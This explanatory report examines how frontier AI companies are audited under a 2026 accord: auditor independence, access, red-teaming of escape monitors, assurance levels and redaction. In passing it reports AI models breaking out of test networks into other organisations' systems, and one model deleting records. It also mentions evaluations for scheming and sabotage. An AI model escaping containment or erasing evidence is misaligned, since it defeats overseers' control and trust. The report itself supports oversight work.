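The third layer adds an auditor from outside the company. Members of an internal team draw a salary from the company, even if they report to its directors. Each company is to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but the signatories did not define these terms. They also did not name any auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). A company could therefore choose a non-profit that tries to make models misbehave, an accounting firm that inspects records, or a consultancy with no experience of either.

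### Evaluators and assurance firms

Technical evaluators, such as METR, test models. Some are more specialised than METR. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research mainly looks for deception and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Assurance firms check a client's claims against evidence, then sign an opinion or issue a certificate. They include accounting firms and specialists in certifying computer security.

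Suppose an evaluator and an assurance firm both examine a company's escape monitor and its alarm reviews. The evaluator could devise escapes that the monitor misses, but probably wouldn't think to ask whether an engineer could have edited the alarm log. The assurance firm would ask that on the first day and would notice that nobody was on duty on Sundays, but it would struggle to devise such escapes.

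Neither can say with much authority whether the company's standard is strict enough. Catching 90% of escapes may be fine for a weak model but reckless for a strong one. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough to settle such questions. An outsider can report that the company met its own target and give an opinion on that target.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional services firm could team up with specialist evaluators, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. The lead auditor might end up lending its name to an audit done entirely by a subcontractor, so they also suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

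Many firms audit ordinary computer security, but there are few evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but a company can't simply hire a government body. If each of the six signatories wanted ten evaluators all year, they would need 60 people, while METR and Apollo Research together had between 36 and 70 employees.

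### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor shouldn't have helped design the controls it judges. Irregular supplied the test environments from which Anthropic's models reached real companies, so it would be assessing its own work if Anthropic hired it to audit containment. It might still make a good auditor for a company that doesn't use its environments.

A firm that earns far more from consulting for a company than from auditing it has a reason to audit it leniently. The United States bars financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries for AI auditors too.

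Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any single client for a large part of their revenue. In other fields the warning threshold is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator that worked only for the six signatories, and charged them equal fees, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. Unequal fees would raise the largest client's share. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, although an evaluator could also take on work outside frontier AI.

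A big accounting firm would easily pass this test because one AI audit would be a tiny part of its income. Philanthropy pays for some of this work, and an evaluator that charged the company nothing would pass too. But it wouldn't necessarily be independent, because it would still need the company's permission to test the next model and might soften a finding to keep that permission.

Individual auditors can have their own conflicts of interest, because many experts in the field used to work for the companies and still hold shares. Excluding all of them would shrink an already small pool. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between a company and its auditor. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent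 employee could work on one narrow technical question without leading the audit.

In financial auditing, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor and can fire it. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a paper from the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, calls audit firms "dependent" for this reason. American law reduces this dependence by having a committee of directors, rather than the executives, choose the auditor. The accord's signatories could easily adopt the same rule, since each has already promised a board committee. That would help, though the company would still pay the auditor.

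An auditor who needs its appointment renewed every year has a reason to please the company it audits. A longer appointment reduces that pressure but gives the auditor time to become friends with the staff. In American financial auditing, the lead partner has to hand over after five years, although the firm can stay. A fixed term of about three years, with no renewal, would suit the accord better in principle, but six companies sharing a handful of evaluators would soon run out of new ones.

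Finally, a company shouldn't be able to drop an auditor quietly after bad findings. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it has to announce the change and disclose recent disagreements, and the outgoing auditor can dispute the company's explanation. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already follow this procedure for their financial audits. For an AI evaluator, the protection would also have to cover access to models, because a company can end the evaluator's work by withholding them, even while the contract is in force.

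### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many of its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it.

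| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Rechecks | Not part of the system | Other staff repeated a random 20% of measurements |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, which are fine specks in the smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a reading met the standard. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). The heaviest polluters accounted for most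 of the reduction.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. That is strong evidence that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution and that their incentives had been the problem. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the new system introduced the random draw, the central pool and the rechecks together.

The conflict of interest carries over to AI almost unchanged, because the accord lets each company choose its auditor and the December commitment is to "hire" one. Other features carry over less well.

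A pollution reading has a legal limit, and someone else can repeat the measurement, but no such number shows whether an AI company's controls work as intended. An AI auditor would rarely need to invent a result to please a client, because it could agree to leave the worst area out of the audit or describe a serious fault gently. Choosing the auditor at random would make it less eager to please, but the company could still argue for a narrow audit.

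A draw also needs enough qualified organisations. If there were eight and half had ties to a given company, that company would draw from four. Some of those would have the wrong skills for the audit. For example, specialists in biological risk should not audit a test network. One evaluator might also be drawn for several companies, which would worry them because it would learn the secrets of direct competitors.

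A regulator also read the reports and could punish the plants, which presumably explains much of the fall in pollution. The accord provides for no such regulator, so a better way of paying AI auditors might produce more honest reports without changing what the companies do.

The rechecks and the central pool look the easiest to copy. A second team could reopen a random fifth of the alarms the auditor examined, or repeat some of the auditor's escape attempts. The six companies could pay into a fund run by someone else. Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's yearly funding at £66 million. If the companies split that amount equally, each would pay £11 million, a small sum for them. If the industry's own Frontier Model Forum ran the fund, the companies would still be jointly choosing their auditors.

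Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and the businesses that buy AI for high-stakes work. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is very little evidence on how well any of these would work for AI, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one. They wanted to see progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. Under the December commitments, six companies will each have hired an auditor directly by that same date.

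### Two proposals from people who sell audits

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses computer security and sells AI audits. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could both satisfy the accord with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, openness about their methods and independent review of their work. Assessors would have to disclose conflicts of interest, including business ties, before starting. They would also state in their reports what they had left out, so that customers didn't mistake a narrow test for approval of the whole system. She also wants the requirements to stay affordable for smaller developers.

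These proposals are sensible, and the rule about omissions would deal with a trick that the accord currently allows. But qualifications, openness, disclosure and review would all leave the company choosing and paying its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

Patrick Sullivan is a vice president at A-LIGN, which also sells audits of this kind, including certification of AI management systems, according to A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan*. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he asks for rules for auditors like himself. He says a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

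The accord's deadline makes auditors more likely to undercut each other. If one firm offers a three-month examination and another offers three weeks at a quarter of the price, either contract lets the company report that it has hired an auditor by 31 December. A company that only wants to meet the deadline has no reason to pay for the longer examination, though one that wants to find its own faults will.

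Sullivan has also worked to define the profession. He leads a working group that produced a "body of knowledge" for AI auditors, and participants at workshops in Spain adopted A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). The group wanted to lay the groundwork for a recognised discipline, so its members evidently didn't think one existed in mid-2025.

Both authors have a commercial interest in strict entry requirements. If only accredited firms could do the work, Schellman and A-LIGN would gain customers and a small non-profit might be shut out. Evaluators have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another evaluator, also calls for accreditation and disclosure. It is mildly reassuring that rival professions agree auditors should disclose their conflicts. Their advice on who is qualified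 deserves more suspicion, because each profession could write the requirements around its own skills.

Accreditation means that another body checks the auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose different levels of accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties, so that a biology evaluator could qualify without being an accountant. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", which frontier AI currently lacks, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Congress created that board after the Enron accounting scandal, and it writes standards, inspects audits and punishes auditors for bad ones.

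### Rules that could fill the gap

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making outside audits compulsory. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. But Bramwell (2026) writes in the summary of *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law relies on "a profession that does not exist". That may be slightly too harsh, since people already do parts of the job, but nobody has yet combined them into a yearly audit with settled rules.

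The later start gives Illinois an advantage because auditors have until 2028 to hire and train people, whereas the accord's signatories have until the end of December. A company covered by both would be wise to choose an auditor who could also do the Illinois audit, and to treat 2027 as practice. If a company picks a weak auditor now, it may have to replace that auditor within about a year.

Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also asked to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. The exception is realistic while assessors are scarce, but a company that doesn't look very hard could use it for years. Meta hadn't signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper.

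International standards provide a more developed system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. Accreditation bodies then check the certifiers. The general rules for certifiers forbid them to certify a system they helped a client set up in the previous two years, and the accord's signatories could adopt that rule immediately.

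A certificate of this kind shows that a company has a process for managing risks, but not whether a particular model can escape from a particular network. Anthropic has earned one, according to Z/Yen's podcast *Patrick Sullivan On The Certifier’s View Of AI Standards And Regulation*, and Anthropic also had to report that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The certificate still has value, but if a company named only its ISO certifier as its accord auditor, the certification wouldn't establish whether its models could escape. Sullivan says people have confused the standard with one for AI security.

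The SOC 2 examination used by American accountants comes closer. In it, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over security and related matters. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that works on insurance for AI agents, now offer this examination together with a certification called AIUC-1. Desai describes the combination as pairing established assurance methods with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The combination joins the two professions much as the accord's wording does.

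Quarterly testing would also roughly keep pace with new models. But the tests are for agents that businesses have deployed, whereas most of the summer's incidents happened while developers were testing their models. The tests would also have to cover training and models that developers never release.

The evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators' pay may not depend on their results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

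| Rule | Main subject | What it would add to the accord | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A compulsory yearly audit from 2028 | Where the auditors will come from |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Company procedures, and those who certify them | Accredited certifiers who can't certify their own advice | Whether a given model is dangerous |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Security controls and AI agents | Records and technical tests in one package | Models in training or used only internally |
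| AEF-1 | Evaluators and their contracts | Pay that doesn't depend on results; disclosure of conflicts | Who chooses the evaluator |

The signatories could combine these without waiting for Congress, perhaps by requiring the ban on auditing one's own advice, the AEF-1 rules on pay and disclosure, and a joint team of evaluators and assurance staff. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published two weeks before the accord, warns that a badly built system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. A company could show customers, and perhaps a court, a certificate for its paperwork even after a model had done serious harm.

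### Which auditor each company uses

The White House statement of 3 December, as The Jerusalem Post and Stan report it, names no auditor for any of the six companies. Some of the companies already work with outsiders, who are plausible candidates. None of the arrangements in the table is a full audit of a company's controls.

| Company | Known outside assessment | Type | Ties and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
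| Anthropic | METR reviewed its 2025 report on sabotage risks; it also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evaluator; certifier | Irregular, a possible candidate, supplied its hacking tests |
| OpenAI | METR analysed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025; Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026 | Evaluators | It has published excerpts from its testing agreements |
| Google | Google DeepMind has used outside assessors | Not specified | Few public details |
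| Meta | Occasional; varies between models | Not specified | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Occasional; varies between models | Not specified | Unclear |

Most of these entries come from Brundage and colleagues and describe the position in January 2026, so companies may have made new arrangements since. Financial ties are especially hard to trace because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and companies sometimes don't disclose who tested a model. An empty entry in the last column therefore isn't evidence that there is no tie.

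METR is the most obvious candidate for both Anthropic and OpenAI because it knows their models and has already examined more than test scores. At Anthropic it reviewed the company's methods and safeguards, and at OpenAI it used private information about the company's plans. If both companies chose it and two or three others followed, a mistake in its methods would affect most of the industry, and because METR is small, it would have trouble checking any one company properly.

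Google, Meta and Nvidia will probably find it easier to hire an assurance firm, since large listed companies deal with such firms all the time. The firm that already audits a company's accounts would be the quickest to hire but a poor choice, because it would have its much larger fee for auditing the accounts to protect. xAI has the hardest task if it is starting from scratch, because it has to find a qualified auditor while five other companies may be looking too.

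## Third layer: what the auditor sees, tests and may publish

The accord leaves each company and its auditor to agree, before the audit starts, on what the auditor will test, by what standard, on which systems and over what period. They also have to agree on what the auditor may see and who decides what to publish. These terms matter about as much as the choice of auditor, because even a skilled, independent auditor can write a useless report if the company shows it only what works.

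### Agreeing on what to test

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "From January to March, our live monitor blocked at least 90% of attempts to leave any network where staff test unreleased models." An auditor could test this claim, unlike "We monitor our models robustly", because it specifies the control, the standard, the systems and the period.

Companies rarely make claims like that about their most worrying risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what they publish about losing control of their models is far too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks outsiders should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, by thinking of ways things could go wrong and then testing for them, as scientists do. This makes sense for a question such as whether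 a model might try to undermine its developers, which nobody has a settled way to measure. But an auditor can use existing methods to check whether a test network has a route to the internet.

The company will usually propose both the claim and the standard for judging it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and to widen the scope in response to what they find. Otherwise, an auditor who is testing for one fault and finds another may have to leave the second out of the report.

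A narrow scope can turn a bad result into a perfect one. In the invented test of an escape monitor, all 16 misses came from one kind of escape, which made up 20 of the 200 attempts. If the contract left that kind out, the auditor would report that the monitor caught 180 out of 180. The report would be true and would reasonably impress a customer, but a model that used the omitted method would still usually get past the monitor. The company might not have meant to hide anything, because its engineers may have listed only the kinds of escape they had thought of.

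A company can get the same effect by offering the auditor one test network out of ten, or a test week that its engineers know about in advance. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company from one part of it an abstraction error. A narrow test can still be good. In July, Apollo Research examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), according to its *Scheming research*. These are important things to test for, but even the best possible result would not show that OpenAI's staff respond to alarms at night.

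### What each kind of access allows

An auditor can't support a conclusion about things it never saw. The kinds of access in the table don't always build on one another, because a company might let an outsider use an unreleased model but refuse to show any logs.

| What the outsider gets | What it can do | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Give it questions and tasks | How the product behaves with its safeguards on |
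| Internal models, with safeguards off | Measure abilities and look for bad behaviour | What the models can do and tend to do in tests |
| The company's own risk report | Check the reasoning | Whether the conclusion follows, if the facts are right and complete |
| Logs, internal data and interviews | Compare claims with records | Whether the company's account matches its records |
| Permission to attack the controls | Stage escapes and other incidents | Whether those controls worked against those attacks at that time |

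*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the report itself, and its three METR authors call it "relatively lightweight". A reviewer who has only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but not incidents the company left out. Anthropic's July account of its break-ins omitted the records that Opus 4.7 deleted, and the company's search had missed a fourth break-in, so someone who reviewed only that account would have missed both.

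METR has had much more access on other occasions. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models wrote as they worked, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI internally. For an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

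Interviews are useful because staff can explain what a strange number means. They are weaker evidence that a control works, since an engineer may mistakenly believe that someone reviews every alarm within a day. An auditor should ask the engineer and then check the answer against the log.

### Tests, replies and repairs

The clearest way to test a monitor is to attack it with the company's permission, which security specialists call red-teaming. METR did this at Anthropic in early 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving agents and also found several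 new weaknesses.

Two people took three weeks to find weaknesses that the company's own staff had missed, so a small team can do this kind of audit. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An auditor should also test the repairs, preferably with a new version of the attack. If the contract ends when the auditor delivers the report, nobody outside the company will do this.

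Before publication, the company should see a draft and be able to correct factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want a structured process for this that gives the company no influence over the conclusions. The company should point out a wrong date for a failure, for example, but the auditor should refuse a request to change "failed" to "performed below expectations".

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms, which let Anthropic veto their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its comments, mostly to wording, and kept all of their conclusions. The terms were bad despite this good outcome, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed, so published reviews will make the veto look harmless.

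A negative review can also lead to a better-informed one. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model, which METR thought was weak evidence of overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on more evidence, including an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and the survey questions. Anthropic had not published any of these documents, and an auditor with no right to call the report inadequate might never have seen them.

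### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean that an outsider spent two weeks with a chatbot or six months with the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thorough an audit was. At the lower levels, an auditor mainly describes one system and takes more of the company's information on trust than at the higher levels, where it examines the company's systems, procedures and risks as a whole.

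AAL-1 corresponds to best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, an auditor would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risk across the whole company.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. For example, it would need to know that nobody had removed the worst transcripts before handing over the rest. There is no practical way to establish that at a large AI developer.

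Any auditor under the accord will therefore assume, at least for now, that the company isn't lying on a large scale. That is fairly safe, because a big deception would require many people to keep quiet, and OpenAI staff have been willing to talk to reporters. Honest mistakes are more likely because they need no conspiracy. An auditor can catch some of them by comparing records that different teams keep, such as a list of test runs and the bills for the computers that ran them.

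The proposal was eight months old when the companies signed the accord, so they could have promised AAL-1 or AAL-2, but they didn't mention any level. Their auditors can still state a level in their reports.

Because even a thorough audit goes out of date, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If an auditor confirms in January that a monitor works, and the company replaces the model behind it in February, the company should stop citing the result until somebody repeats the test.

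### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six companies have announced arrangements for embedded assessors, outsiders who have continuing access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic mentioned its promise under the accord and announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to 春夏冬's Japanese account of the deal, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, and they have company hardware and a place to work.

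Anthropic compares the team to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison describes the team's access better than its power, because Anthropic can send the team home and a bank can't do that to its examiners. METR decides what to conclude, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

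Access alone doesn't guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR deal that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An outsider may learn a lot about a company by reading thousands of internal messages, but another outsider should be able to repeat the important tests and get much the same answer.

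OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Four assessors with such different skills should notice more than one would. But splitting the work creates gaps between their scopes, and all four could miss a failure there, so someone should compare the scopes with a full list of OpenAI's controls. The delays could also matter, because a report that arrives three months late may describe a model that OpenAI is about to replace.

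METR now has a role at both companies, so it can compare them, which no employee of either could do. It may not be able to publish the comparison. Neither company has said that it will use these arrangements to meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor, but they will probably play some part.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an outsider with good access can learn and how much of it the public gets to read. METR wanted to know whether and by how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If models help build their successors, a company could go from a manageable model to a dangerous one before outsiders have finished testing the first.

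The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released and the dates when most employees could start using them. An outsider who sees only public launches would date some of that progress months too late or miss it altogether. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

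The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
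| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic would have made about 23 months of progress in a year. At 1.1 times it would have made 13 months, and at 2.9 times almost three years. The 95% interval looks fairly narrow only because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of method. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster than it was.

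METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain, and other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls very little weight. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

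All of these figures concern tasks with a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) finds it unclear how well they apply to messier work. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out this limit and describes Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

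METR also disclosed two awkward facts. One of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which readers know only because METR reported it. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question. Many people would have wanted to see the result, because a company can easily say that safety is a priority, and its use of computing power is one of the few ways to test that.

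Anthropic had already published its own account in August. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

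The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a company can base a decision on it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's view, the August report had therefore understated the acceleration but was right about the immediate danger.

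Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". That falls short of accepting METR's reading of July, and METR's review may not have caused the decision. But Anthropic's public position did move toward METR's within a week of METR questioning how Anthropic read its own threshold.

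### Whether this counts under the accord

The accord's third layer is about whether a company's controls work, but METR mainly studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A company could have excellent or terrible controls whether its models are improving quickly or slowly, so the speed estimate alone doesn't satisfy the third layer.

A reasonable counterargument is that the first layer's controls include monitoring what models can do, and a measure of AI-driven progress is part of that monitoring. When METR checked the August report, it was therefore checking whether Anthropic had interpreted that measure correctly. This comes much closer to the accord's wording, but the measure is only one of many warning signs, and the check doesn't show whether a test network is sealed.

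METR's attacks on monitoring systems fit the wording best, because they directly tested whether the systems caught what they should. But the exercise at Anthropic took place in March and covered only part of the company's systems. Anthropic has since changed much of its monitoring, so it would need a new exercise. If it names METR as its auditor in December, what it has asked METR to do next will matter most.

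The November assessment doesn't clearly match one of the assurance levels either. The confidential data went well beyond what most outsiders see, which suggests AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit also covers the risks of the company as a whole, and this assessment covered a single question. METR's wider access since October could support an assessment closer to AAL-2, if METR uses it to examine the controls.

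### What readers lose through redaction

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report. It left the main conclusions in, but METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic says the October agreement allows it to require "narrow" redactions, but a cut of this size is hard to call narrow.

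METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Cotra explains that publishing only a verdict causes problems even when the evaluator is honest. Readers can't tell a careful evaluator from a sloppy or friendly one, so a company loses little by hiring a friendly one. Other developers can't copy a safeguard that works if nobody describes it in detail. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less than employees do from faster development, can't join the debate about what the standards should be.

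Some of the companies' reasons for secrecy are good. Anthropic points out that some of its safety information could help malicious people, and that facts about computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

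Anyone who worries about the pace of AI should take that last reason seriously, because publishing methods for faster research would speed up everyone. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which suggests its criticism may be milder than it would otherwise be.

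Sharing secrets with an evaluator also creates a risk that they leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that others had probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group got any sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name. Having evaluators work on the company's laptops in its office presumably helps too, since fewer secrets leave the building.

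An outsider who has seen the full text can also judge the redactions. METR (2025) did so for an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Every auditor under the accord should be free to publish such a judgment, because it lets readers learn whether the company has misused redactions while the redacted material stays secret.

Audits of controls should need fewer redactions than METR's work on the speed of research did. A rival can't train a better model by learning that a monitor caught 92% of planted escapes, or that staff opened six alarms late. Publishing details of an unrepaired weakness is riskier, because attackers could use them and a future model might read them. A short delay suits these details better than a permanent redaction, since the auditor can publish them once the company has fixed the fault. Brundage and colleagues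 would give the company's board the full report and let the public read a summary or a redacted version.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What claim did the auditor test? | One that could have turned out false | "The company takes safety seriously" |
| Who set the standard? | The auditor, or the company before testing began | The company, after it knew the results |
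| Which models and systems did the audit cover? | A full list, with the omissions and the reasons for them | "Selected systems" |
| Did it cover training and models used only inside the company? | Yes, by name or code name | Only products on sale |
| What period did it cover? | Several months, with unannounced tests | One week that staff knew about |
| What could the auditor see? | Logs, staff, internal models and the controls themselves | Documents that the company had chosen |
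| Did the company refuse anything or drop part of the plan? | The auditor lists each refusal | No mention of the subject |
| Did the auditor try to break the controls? | Yes, with the number of attempts and failures | It reviewed the policies |
| Could the company veto, delay or cut the report? | It could correct facts and make marked cuts, which the auditor has judged | It had a veto, or the terms are secret |
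| Do the main findings depend on hidden evidence? | The auditor says which ones do | Nobody can tell |
| Has anyone checked the repairs? | The auditor repeated the tests and gives the dates | The company says it has fixed everything |
| When does the result expire? | At a stated date, or after a stated change | Never |

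## Fourth layer: an independent committee of the board

An auditor can describe a fault but can't make the company repair it, so the signatories gave the power to require repairs to a committee of each company's board of directors. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so they divide the work among committees, which are small groups of directors that each take charge of one subject, such as executives' pay. Under Delaware law, a board can give a committee most of its own powers, and the committee's decisions then bind the company.

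### Who counts as independent

The accord has no definition of "independent", so companies will probably borrow one from the American stock exchanges, which require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board has to decide that a director has no relationship with the company that would compromise their judgement. Some facts also rule a director out automatically. On Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed, these include:

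- working for the company in the past three years
- receiving more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of that period, apart from directors' fees
- having a close relative who was one of its executive officers in that period
- running a business whose payments to or from the company exceed 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue, or $200,000 if that is more

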